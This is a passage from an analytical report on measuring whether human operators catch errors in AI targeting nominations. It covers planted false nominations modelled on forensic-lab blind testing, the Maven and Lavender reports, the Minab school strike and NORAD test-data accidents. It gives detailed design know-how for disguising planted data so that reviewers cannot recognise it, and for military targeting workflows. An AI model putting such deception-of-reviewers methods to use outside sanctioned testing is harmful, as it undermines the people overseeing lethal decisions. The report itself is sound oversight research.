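Analysts completed 901 mock cases by the end of 2018, and the laboratory judged every one satisfactory, including some that contained lapses. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. They went ahead with the drug analysis, which made the fingerprint request void. The laboratory added a third check but did not count the case as a failure.

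When analysts reported something unexpected, it was because the Quality Division had prepared the test incorrectly. One analyst found methamphetamine in a cocaine sample that the division had contaminated. Planted nominations could go wrong in the same way. If designers chose an image of farmland that they believed was empty but that contained a rocket launcher, the programme would record a correct approval as a miss.

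Scoring is simplest when the answer is a number. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) reports on 317 mock cases, 89 without alcohol and 228 at one of five concentrations. The laboratory found no alcohol in any of the 89. For the five concentrations, its average results were between 0.4 and 6.3 percent below the target, within the measurement uncertainty of about 9 percent. By the rule of three, one can conclude from 89 negative results only that the false-positive rate is probably below about 3.4 percent, and the laboratory needed nearly three years to collect them.

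Firearms examiners make a judgement more like a confirming operator's. They compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases under a microscope and decide whether the same gun fired them. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 570 determinations from 51 mock cases between December 2015 and June 2021. None of the determinations was unsatisfactory, but many were inconclusive.

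The laboratory had to drop 12 of the 570 because it no longer knew the right answer. Either staff had forgotten to mark those bullets with invisible ink or the marks had rubbed off. Another 29 involved fragments and other items that were never suitable for comparison. The rest break down as follows.

| | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 267 | 37 |
| Inconclusive | 119 | 106 |
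| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 386 | 143 |

Ignoring the inconclusive answers gives no errors in 304 answers. Counting the inconclusive answers as failures gives a failure rate of 43 percent overall and 74 percent when the guns were different.

Neuman and colleagues argue that an inconclusive answer is not an error, because a bullet may be too damaged to settle the question and examiners who had to say yes or no might make mistakes. Inconclusive answers could also be less common in real casework, since the laboratory deliberately submitted difficult items, such as bullets fired from Glock pistols, which tend to mark them poorly. These points are reasonable, but excluding inconclusive answers leaves only 37 definite answers to support the claim that examiners never matched bullets or cartridge cases from different guns. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a false-match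 rate of up to 8 percent, and the true limit is probably higher because many of the comparisons came from the same case.

Inconclusive answers were 2.4 times as common when the guns were different as when they were the same, so examiners may have leaned towards "different" but been unwilling to write it down. The mix of bullets and cartridge cases could explain part of this, since examiners found bullets much harder to judge.

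### Scoring a deferred nomination

Deferring a nomination is like giving an inconclusive answer, and the choice of scoring rule matters as much. Suppose operators reject 60 of 100 planted nominations, defer 30 and approve 10. Their catch rate is 90 percent if deferrals count as catches, 60 percent if they count as misses, and 86 percent if they are left out, so a commander could choose whichever figure looked best.

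It would be better to publish all three counts and follow each deferred nomination to a final decision. An operator who defers a false nomination prevents a strike for the moment, but may approve the nomination an hour later when the queue has grown.

Nominations known to be correct would help to interpret the deferrals. If the same operators also deferred 30 of 100 correct nominations, their deferrals would not show whether they had noticed the errors. If they deferred only five, most of their deferrals of false nominations would reflect real suspicion.

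An operator is sometimes right to defer, because the available images can't show what the object is. Whoever designs a planted target should decide in advance whether a careful operator ought to reject it or ask for more evidence. Supervisors who decide afterwards may be tempted to excuse a colleague. The firearms section of the Houston Forensic Science Center did not always record which items it expected to be inconclusive, which Neuman and colleagues say made the data hard to analyse. The center now requires criteria to be set in advance when a section uses a mock case as an internal proficiency test.

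Shared decisions need more detailed records. In one Houston case, the first examiner called two bullets inconclusive and the second correctly matched them. After discussing it, they settled on inconclusive, and their manager agreed because the bullets were distorted. Two operators might similarly agree to defer a nomination that one of them had rightly rejected, and a log of only the final decision would not show that one operator had caught the error.

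### How staff recognise the tests

Houston's analysts recognised 51 of the 901 mock cases, or about 6 percent. They spotted 31 of 284 drug cases but only one of 107 fingerprint comparisons. Many of the clues had nothing to do with the evidence. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer's, and some blood kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. Two drug analysts who worked near each other noticed that their samples gave almost identical results. A fingerprint analyst found prints on a crowbar where nobody using it would have put their hands. One firearms examiner correctly suspected that a gun was a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

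Similarly, even if the image in a planted nomination were perfect, an operator could recognise the nomination as planted from an odd timestamp, a repeated serial number or the name of a sensor that was not flying that day.

The 6 percent includes only the cases that analysts reported. To encourage reports, the laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a mock case and explains how, and charges one dollar for a wrong guess. The explanations have helped the Quality Division make later cases more convincing, and its staff began writing messily or with their non-dominant hand. But Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. Weapon operators with a similar incentive might look for fakes instead of machine errors. Houston does not appear to have published a later count of recognised cases.

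A Dutch study measured suspicion more systematically. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2018) describes 21 tests that the police disguised as real cases and sent to the Netherlands Forensic Institute in 2015 and 2016. Examiners knew that an unknown number of tests might arrive from any source. After every case, real or not, they recorded on a questionnaire whether they thought it was a test.

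Examiners recognised three of the 21 tests, or 14 percent. In all three, the cartridge cases came from different guns of the same type. This is unusual in real casework, but test designers like it because it gives examiners the chance to make a false match. Targeting tests have the same problem. Designers will want to plant false nominations that tempt operators into a mistake, and operators may learn that suspiciously tempting nominations are tests.

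The police made eight of the tests look as if they came from Caribbean islands with ties to the Netherlands, and arranged a mock signed invoice for those supposedly from St Maarten. Examiners mistook seven of these tests, and no others, for real cases because they didn't expect tests from so far away. Kerkhoff and colleagues concede that the disguise won't work again now that the examiners know about it.

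The institute's examiners drew 53 conclusions in the 21 tests (39 excluding the tests they recognised), and none was wrong. With so few conclusions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6.8 percent.

#### Does recognition spoil the measurement?

If operators recognise a few of the planted errors as tests, the measured catch rate rises only slightly. Say they catch 80 percent of the errors they believe to be genuine and reject every planted error they recognise. If they recognise 6 percent of the planted errors, the measured catch rate is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.80, or 81 percent. At the Dutch figure of 14 percent, it is 83 percent. It reaches 90 percent only if they recognise half. Excluding recognised plants from the calculation would remove most of this overestimate, but it depends on operators admitting that they recognised them.

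Mistaking a real case for a test may be more dangerous. The Dutch examiners also suspected eight of 779 real cases, about 1 percent, so only three of their 11 suspicions were right. An operator who reviews 800 nominations a month and makes this mistake as often would take about eight real nominations for tests. If every plant is false, the operator will probably reject all eight, and most of them will be real targets. If the programme also plants known-correct nominations, an operator might approve one of the eight carelessly, believing that the interlock would stop the strike. But the interlock stops only plants, so the strike could go ahead.

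Asking operators after each decision whether they suspected a test, as the Dutch did, would at least show how often they do. But the question might also keep the tests on their minds, so asking about a random sample of decisions may be wiser.

### Secret, declared blind or announced

A testing programme that staff don't know exists should give the least distorted picture of their ordinary work. The large gap at the clinical laboratories came from tests of this kind. But staff can't consent to tests they don't know about, and the secret lasts only until someone recognises a planted case. After that, operators may wonder what else their commanders have disguised, and their behaviour will change anyway.

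Secret tests are also difficult to organise across many sites. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, a 2022 study involving many organisations, announced its tests because keeping participants unaware would have posed "nearly insurmountable logistical challenges" and might have compromised their anonymity.

When staff know that a blind programme exists, they can object or ask questions. The radiologists gave written consent, and the Dutch examiners were told about their study beforehand. Soldiers may have less freedom to refuse, but they could still know the rules. The Dutch researchers also announced the study in a journal before it ended and promised to publish the results whatever they were. A high catch rate would be more believable from an armed force that had made a similar commitment.

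The disadvantage of unannounced test cases is that people may take extra care when anything could be a test, a condition airport screeners also work under. This matters less in a permanent programme, because real nominations benefit from the extra care too.

Trust also depends on how the results are used. Houston's analysts can cite theirs in court as evidence of their competence, and Moral and colleagues report that the programme has made staff more confident as witnesses. Operators who confirm target nominations have no similar way to benefit from a good score. If the only consequence of a test were punishment for failing it, they would have a strong reason to look for planted nominations and share what they found.

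Announced tests are the easiest to agree to, but they measure what people can do when they try their best, so they are useful as an upper limit on routine performance. Operators who miss 20 percent of errors in an announced exercise are unlikely to do better at the end of a long shift. Passing an announced test is much weaker evidence of how they work on other days.

A declared blind programme looks like the best compromise for regular measurement, with an occasional announced session for comparison. The designers would also need to know how hard each planted nomination is to catch. Houston's fingerprint section offers a model. According to CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, the laboratory's Quality Division inserted 376 prints into 144 mock cases over two years, and researchers then used software measures of print quality to see whether quality affected the examiners'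 conclusions.

### Planting errors in AI output

Businesses that use AI have begun to worry about the same problem. In a survey of 230 US bank professionals, 34 percent chose reviewers' tendency to defer to algorithms as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, making it the most common answer. In *Another potential AI problem*, the American Banker article that reports the survey, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies periodically inject errors into AI output, track whether reviewers notice them and share the results anonymously with the whole team.

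This is close to the reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues proposed, though anonymous results would make it harder to judge individuals. That could be an advantage if it made reviewers less afraid of the tests. Coney also recommends asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check the AI's work. Reviewers who are confident but often wrong have probably stopped checking properly.

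An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, argues that the law should require randomised trials of human oversight for each high-risk use of AI, and that nobody should deploy a system in its current form if it produces biases that human reviewers can't prevent. It cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds with the algorithm and an explanation of how it worked. If operators are similar, they won't learn to catch a faulty machine's errors from experience alone.

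None of these proposals includes results, and no organisation appears to have published a trial in 2025 or 2026 that planted errors in AI output during real work and counted how many the reviewers caught. A bank would be a much safer place to start than a targeting unit. Coney wants companies to plant errors in AI output and also audit it for real errors that reviewers missed. For loan documents, auditors can usually establish the truth from the original records, so a bank could compare how often reviewers catch planted errors with how often they catch the AI's own, which a targeting unit would struggle to do.

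## How targets are confirmed in current operations, and how a planted nomination would be built

A planted nomination has to look like an ordinary one, so its designers need to know how many nominations operators review, how long each review takes and what evidence appears on the screen. Armed forces publish very little of this. Most of the public information comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, and from Israel's earlier war in Gaza.

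### What US officials have said about Maven

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gathers the official statements about it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems, but they can now pick a target, choose a unit and weapon to attack it, and start the attack from a single screen.

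On 8 April the White House said that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and that all of them were legitimate. That is an average of about 340 a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the opening day's total at more than 1,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an official statement that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds. But the Pentagon does not appear to have published how many nominations its operators rejected or how long they spent on each.

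The official strike counts alone are not enough to calculate how long people spent reviewing each target. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people work in parallel, and planners had chosen some of the targets long before the war. Reviewing all 1,000 in a day would take 125 people on eight-hour shifts if each target took one person an hour, but only five people if each took two minutes.

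A programme covering the whole force would probably have enough work to draw on. An insertion rate of 2 percent would have produced about 260 plants in those 38 days, somewhat more than the 200 per period needed to detect a fall in the force's catch rate from 90 to 80 percent.

### What the press has reported about Maven

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the stages of review, relying on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. A fixed site such as a naval base is usually a "deliberate" target, which planners select in advance. It goes on a list that US Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers look at the target again. If they notice something odd, they normally ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images for changes. AI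 mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, which get much less preparation.

Reports differ on how much the software proposes by itself. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model that ran inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. This difference matters for measurement because, if several analysts gradually turn a point of interest into a target, there may be no single moment when someone accepts or refuses the machine's proposal.

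Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, calls the time operators have to review each target "exceedingly small", but he gives no figure. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike.

There is also little public evidence about how often Maven is wrong. Air Force Times repeats figures from 2024 that put its accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and below 30 percent in bad conditions. These figures are old, and they measure how well the software recognised objects, not the share of nominations that are false when they reach an operator. If that share were near 40 percent, there would be little need to plant false nominations, because investigators could find plenty of real errors to score in a random sample of ordinary ones.

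### The disputed reports about Lavender

The best-known figure for review time is about 20 seconds per target, and it comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

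The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently. In the commentary *The Triage Trap*, US Army Reserve officer Talbert (2026) calls the reporting politically contested. Outsiders have had no way to check how long the reviews took.

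If the officers' account is right, one person could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The catch rate would also depend heavily on which false nominations were planted. Operators who only checked for a man's voice would reject nearly every planted woman and approve nearly every planted male civilian, such as a baker, so designers could get almost any catch rate by changing the proportion of each.

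### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and other reports give totals as high as almost 200. US officials have told several news organisations that the strike was American. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school was inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guards naval base until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016.

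As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the school strike. According to Associated Press (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school, yet more than 120 days later the government had neither released its findings nor directly accepted blame. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported the pressure from Congress in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The same month, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence.

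The most detailed press account of the cause is the Wall Street Journal's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of an article by the journalist Katrina Manson. Citing anonymous sources, it reports that an intelligence analyst noticed years before the strike that the site had become a school. The analyst recorded this, in 2019 according to one source, in a digital system that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff checked the site repeatedly in later years without correcting the database. The article also cites an earlier New York Times report that targeting staff had used images nobody had updated for seven years.

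Accounts of AI's part in the strike conflict. In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Albergotti's sources agreed. The Asser Institute's legal analysis, *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, also noted that Maven's Claude-powered tools had not necessarily played a part. But Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon's investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had both contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. A machine may not have nominated the school, since Albergotti's sources think the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades.

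#### What a plant modelled on Minab would measure

Suppose a tester builds a planted nomination on the same pattern. The record lists the site as a naval base, the old satellite image shows one, and the coordinates match. Nothing on the operator's screen suggests a school. Even careful operators can't tell this plant from a correct nomination, so they will reject it about as often as they reject correct ones. If they wrongly reject 5 percent of correct nominations, they will catch about 5 percent of such plants by accident.

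Mixing plants of the Minab kind with ordinary ones would distort the overall catch rate. Suppose operators catch 80 percent of ordinary plants and 5 percent of the Minab kind. If designers replace 20 of every 100 ordinary plants with the Minab kind, the measured catch rate falls to 0.80 × 80 + 0.20 × 5, or 65 percent, although the operators are working as before. A commander might then send them for retraining instead of repairing the database.

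In Minab, though, there was contradicting evidence. According to Albergotti, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* adds that the school had been visible on the internet for years. Whether a similar plant tests the operator depends on how much of this evidence the operator could reach. If the operator approves the target without opening a recent image that is one click away, the review has failed. If the only warning is in a system the operator can't open, the data supply has failed. Designers should record where the contradicting evidence is for each plant and report the two cases separately.

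Auditors could test the data supply without deceiving anyone. They could list 50 sites known to have changed use, such as a barracks that became a clinic, and check how many of the changes appear at the operator's station. Much of the data may be out of date. Manson's sources say that some target data for low-priority areas such as Syria were 10 to 20 years out of date in the mid-2010s, and that updating several thousand targets in North Korea took more than a year. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, says that staff added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the Iran war, which left more to check.

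### Where planted nominations could come from

No design has been published, so testers would have to base theirs on the kinds of mistakes machines make and on experience in airports and laboratories. There are three obvious sources, and a programme would probably need more than one.

**Confirmed past errors** are the most realistic, because a machine made the mistake with real sensor data. The certainty that a nomination was wrong depends on the investigation behind it, so one that troops on the ground found to be a grain store is much better material than one that an analyst later doubted. Enemy decoys can also qualify, and capturing one, such as an inflatable launcher, confirms that it is fake. Talbert mentions reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons. But a good decoy may look exactly like the real thing, in which case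 approving it is weak evidence that the operator is bad at catching errors.

Recorded machine errors become harder to reuse as they age. Long winter shadows and bare trees would give away a February image in July, so testers might have to hold it until the following winter. A network retrained on its past false detections may also no longer make the same mistake, so testers could run the old footage through the current version and keep only what it still nominates. Famous cases would not work, because operators would recognise them. Many American operators, for example, have probably seen the footage of the August 2021 US strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians after a misidentification, a case Crootof (2026) recalls in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

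**Old correct nominations with changed details** are easier to obtain. A tester could replace a rocket launcher in an image with a lorry, or keep the image and move the coordinates 300 metres onto a clinic. However, the change may not make the nomination false. A civilian lorry beside a rocket battery might be delivering rockets, so an operator could reasonably approve it. The main advantage is that the unaltered original can serve as a known-correct nomination. If different operators see the two versions, any difference in their decisions beyond chance must come from the changed detail.

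**Synthetic images and records** give designers the most control. They can make a hundred versions of a scene, with the decisive clue a little more visible in each, and use each version only once. Because nothing depicted exists, the picture can't contain a real target. But if operators disagree about whether a blurred shape is a crane or a missile, there is no real object to inspect, so the only answer is what the designer intended. A synthetic image also has to reproduce the blur and noise of a particular sensor, and operators who use that sensor all day may notice when it doesn't.

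| Source | Certainty that it is false | Realism | Likely tell-tale signs | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed past errors | High if someone inspected the object or site | Highest | Wrong season, old software's habits, operators' memories | Poor, and the supply is small |
| Altered correct nominations | Depends on the change | High outside the altered part | Edited edges, feeds that disagree | Several versions, but the same scene |
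| Synthetic images and records | High by design, but with nothing to inspect | Uncertain | Wrong noise, lighting or movement | Rarely necessary |

### Making the evidence agree

Operators seldom see an image by itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, which combines satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. A planted nomination in such a system needs a matching trace in every source that would have picked up a real object.

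A planted nomination should contain only one contradiction, the intended one that reveals the machine's mistake. Suppose that, by accident, the video shows a lorry driving north while its track on the map runs south. The operator rejects the nomination, and the programme records a catch. But the operator was reacting to the mismatch, either because it looked like a forgery or because the data was confusing, and might have approved the same lorry if the feeds had agreed. Accidental contradictions get harder to avoid as the number of sources grows. Video, map, radar, intercepted signals and a text summary make ten pairs of sources to check against each other, and eight sources make 28.

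The machine's output for a plant also has to look real. If plants tend to carry a confidence score of 0.6 and real nominations 0.9, operators will learn to reject low scores. Scores on plants should be distributed like scores on the machine's real errors, many of which may score high. If software normally writes the text summary, the same software should write the plant's summary from the planted evidence, since a human tester would probably phrase it differently.

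Talbert suggests hiding the confidence score until the operator has recorded a first judgement. Each plant would then measure the operator's judgement before and after seeing the score. If 85 of 100 operators reject a plant at first and 12 of them change their minds after seeing a score of 0.94, the final catch rate is 73 percent, and the score accounts for 12 of the 27 misses. The screen layout can also matter. Talbert argues that approval becomes the default if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one. Testing the same plants on screens with and without the extra clicks would show how much those clicks lower the catch rate.

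### When the operator asks for more

A careful operator may ask for another sensor pass, but a drone sent to the spot would find no lorry. Sending one would also be expensive and could take coverage away from genuine targets or friendly troops. The software therefore has to intercept the request before anyone acts on it. It could then wait about as long as a real pass would take and supply a second recording that testers prepared earlier. If they prepared none, the test should end there, and the record should include the operator's request.

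Calling a colleague causes a similar problem. Maven's picture is shared, so if the planted track appears on only one screen, the colleague will say nothing is there. If it appears on every screen, people outside the test may start to plan around it. One solution is to name a small control team in advance and route questions about planted nominations to it, as exercise staff do when they play outside units. The team could answer routine questions from a prepared file and reveal the test if anyone was about to move an aircraft, a unit or a weapon.

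When a colleague helps the operator, the decision belongs to both of them. The programme should not penalise the operator for asking, because asking is often the best thing to do, but it should mark the result as joint and keep it out of individual scores.

### A lorry nominated as a missile launcher

Suppose one of the machine's known errors is mistaking lorries with long loads for missile launchers. This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the choices designers would face.

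#### Building the plant

Testers park a civilian lorry carrying steel pipes under a tarpaulin on a training range that resembles the area of operations. They film it with the same type of drone that the unit uses, on two passes from different angles. Because they loaded the lorry themselves, they know what it carries. They run the footage through the current software and keep a 50-second clip in which the software nominates the lorry as a launcher with a score of 0.88. The plant contains a genuine machine error about a real object, although the testers staged the scene. They transfer the scene to a plausible location in the unit's area and add a matching map track and text summary.

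For the first 35 seconds the lorry looks much like a launcher. Then it turns, and the operator can see that the ends of the pipes stick out over the tailgate and that there is no launch rail, lifting arm or stabilising legs. This should lead the operator to reject the nomination.

Before using a planted nomination, testers try it on 20 experienced analysts from another unit. Ten see the whole clip and ten see a version that stops before the turn. If most of the first ten reject the nomination and point to the pipes, the cue is fair. If most of the second ten also reject it, they are relying on something other than the intended cue, and the testers have to find out what. The testers also ask the analysts whether anything looked staged.

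#### Setting the time

Operators should have as much time to decide on a planted nomination as on a real one. Suppose operators in this unit usually decide within four minutes, and a nomination lapses after half an hour. An operator who watches the whole clip sees the cue within the first minute, so four minutes is enough. Plants should arrive at random times, including the busiest hours. If testers inserted them only when the queue was short, to avoid disturbing operations, they would measure operators at their best.

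#### Counting the answers

Over several months, 100 operators each see the lorry once. Those who defer receive the second recording after 12 minutes, which shows the pipes clearly.

| First response | Operators | Finally rejected | Finally approved | Still open after half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 62 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Defer | 24 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 19 | 4 |

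Of the 96 operators who reached a final decision, 77 rejected the lorry, so the catch rate is 80 percent. The four open cases should appear next to that figure, since the rate would be 77 percent if all four were misses and 81 percent if all were catches. An approval counts as a miss even though an interlock prevents any strike.

Talbert proposes that whoever authorises a strike should first write one sentence explaining why the target qualifies. If operators also had to write a sentence when they rejected a nomination, the programme could separate those who saw the mistake from those who stopped the strike for another reason. Suppose 68 of the 77 mention the pipes or the missing launch equipment, and nine write that houses were too close or that the target was a low priority. All 77 rejections count towards the catch rate, but those nine operators might have approved the same lorry in an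 empty field.

Viewing times help to explain the misses. If 11 of the 14 operators who approved immediately had stopped the clip before the lorry turned, they never saw the cue. Those 11 would gain little from training in recognising launchers, and would instead need more time to watch the clip or a reason to use the time they have.

Finally, testers could film a real launcher of the enemy's type in the same spot and show it to another 100 operators. If 10 percent reject it, the operators' sensitivity, *d′*, to this kind of error is about 2.1. If 60 percent reject it, the catch rate for the lorry is much less impressive, because operators also reject most real launchers.

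### Which systems suit the method

Planting false nominations works best where a machine makes a distinct proposal and a person records an answer. Wood and colleagues distinguish systems that advise, recommend and execute. A system that recommends targets fits the method well. A system that only advises, for instance by summarising reports, can still mislead an operator, but the result may be a slightly worse plan hours later rather than a yes or no that can be counted. A system that executes its own decisions has no confirming operator to test.

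False nominations are also easier to plant when testers can establish what the object is. A tester can look under a tarpaulin, but it is much harder to know whether a particular man belongs to an armed group. Testers of a system like the one described in the Lavender reports would therefore struggle to find nominations that were certainly false. They could invent people, or use volunteers from their own side whose phone records happened to resemble a militant's, but it would be hard to show that these were like the system's real mistakes.

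Some errors in matching weapons to targets may be easier to plant than false targets. In a US Air Force exercise near Las Vegas in 2025, software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans for attacking a target, while human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, some of the software's plans would not have worked, for example because they paired an infrared-guided weapon with cloudy weather. The weather report and the weapon's manual are enough to prove such a plan wrong. But catching this error shows only that operators check how to strike, not whether they would notice that the target was a school.

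The time available matters most. Lowrance and colleagues explain that under US doctrine, deliberate targeting usually takes place 24 to 96 hours before an attack. An operator can open old images, ask questions and wait for an answer, and the control team has hours to withdraw a plant that is causing trouble. Newly detected targets leave less time, perhaps only minutes before a vehicle drives off. Planting is still feasible, but the prepared answers have to arrive quickly, and checking a plant takes time away from real targets.

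Planting false nominations is poorly suited to missile defence. A missile travelling at 1,500 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in the ten seconds an operator spends on a planted track. If a real missile arrives in that time, people on the operator's own side may die because of the test. If planting made operators readier to reject nominations, it would also increase the risk that they reject a real missile and let it through. Talbert accepts that some safeguards on human judgement have to be relaxed when survival depends on acting within seconds.

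Missile-defence crews still make the kind of mistake that planted nominations are meant to measure. Talbert writes that crews in the 2003 Patriot incidents trusted the system's classification over human observations that contradicted it. A simulator could present a crew with the same conflict, at the same speed, while another crew stays on live duty. The simulator crew would know that no missile was coming, so its catch rate would probably be higher than on a real shift.

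## Accidents with simulated data in live military systems, and the safeguards they imply

A simulator keeps fictional targets away from real weapons, and planting false nominations in a live queue removes that protection. Fictional data has already caused accidents in military systems that people trusted. The best-documented ones happened at the North American air defence command (NORAD), which the US and Canada run jointly to watch for missile and bomber attacks.

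### The false missile attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, the warning display at NORAD's command post in Colorado showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. A test scenario had entered the live display, and the computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as they would in a real attack.

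NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was fictional, so they started the procedures for a real one. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a history based on declassified documents, reports that ten fighters took off, and that the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

Officers at other command posts could check the warning because some sensors also sent their data directly to those posts. Within a minute, they saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that officials conclusively judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm, and that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times, with three minutes of test data and eight minutes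 before NORAD declared there was no attack.

Nobody fully explained how the simulated data got into the live system. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was supposed to run a simulated world war on an off-line backup system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Brown's memo didn't satisfy the White House. Source notes in the State Department's *National Security Policy* record Carter's complaint that he should have heard about the mistake immediately, and an aide's comment that it was "not possible to figure out what happened".

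Brown assured Carter that the incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating with and warning everyone concerned. NORAD also built a separate test centre outside its command post, at a cost of $16 million according to the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

### More false warnings in 1980

Before the new centre opened, test data reached the live system twice more by other routes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both incidents. On 5 March 1980, testers ran simulated missiles through a new radar that had not yet entered service. The radar's computer classified one as a real target and reported it to NORAD, whose staff recognised the error at once.

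The next day, during a test of a warning satellite's ground links, someone at a station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real data. This time the organisers had notified all participants 72 hours ahead, turned on test lights at NORAD and kept a voice line open to every command post that used the data. Probably because of these preparations, everyone concerned immediately knew what had happened and no forces reacted.

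A third kind of false warning came from messages meant only to test communication lines. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that NORAD constantly sent these messages to other command posts in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June a faulty chip changed some of the zeros to 2s, and bomber crews at Strategic Air Command ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Three days later NORAD reproduced the error while looking for its cause, and the crews started their engines again.

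NORAD's staff could not see what their computers were sending to the other command posts until engineers added a display of outgoing messages. The engineers also added an alarm for any message that reported missiles and a separate format for line checks. In testimony four years after its report, GAO blamed the false warnings of this period on the chip and "lax test procedures".

### Exercise tracks on 11 September 2001

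NORAD was in the middle of an exercise called Vigilant Guardian when hijackers attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. oredigger61's *9-11*, a blog post based on audio recordings from NORAD's north-eastern sector, finds no exercise activity on the operations floor when the hijackings began. But nobody had turned off the exercise's simulated radar feed, which apparently started at about 09:30, while staff were searching their scopes for American Airlines Flight 11, which had already crashed about 45 minutes earlier.

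At 09:30:16 someone, probably the officer in charge of the floor, ordered staff to "turn the sim switches off". Nine seconds later someone repeated the order to all the radar trackers. According to the post, the feed was a brief interruption and did not interfere with the response. NORAD first called for an end to all exercise inputs at about 10:11, although another post by oredigger61 gives the time as 10:03.

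The exercise seems to have confused people more than the simulated tracks did. *Validating a Model of Team Collaboration* (Donaldson and Johnson, 2008), a thesis that analyses the sector's recordings, reports that officials were at first unsure whether the hijackings were real. Global News' *Not a drill* reports similar disbelief at Canada's air force headquarters in Winnipeg. Neither account establishes how much the confusion delayed the response.

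### Hiding the test from one person

No public manual or safety report seems to explain how current air-defence and naval systems separate real tracks from those generated by a built-in training mode. The older NORAD records show several methods: a separate test centre, a different message format, a switch at each position, and lights and announcements that alerted everyone to a test.

Most of these methods depend on people seeing which data is simulated, but a planted nomination only works as a test if the confirming operator can't tell it is simulated. The software therefore has to keep simulated data separate from real data, and people other than the operator have to know about the test.

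Planting false nominations also weakens the check that exposed the false attack warning in 1979, when officers compared their sources and found that they conflicted. The sources behind a well-made false nomination match, so comparing them would not expose one that reached the wider system, and the safeguards cannot depend on someone noticing that something looks wrong.

### The interlock

Each planted nomination would carry a tag in its data that the operator's screen would not show. The software that passes approved targets to weapons would have to read the tag before doing anything else.

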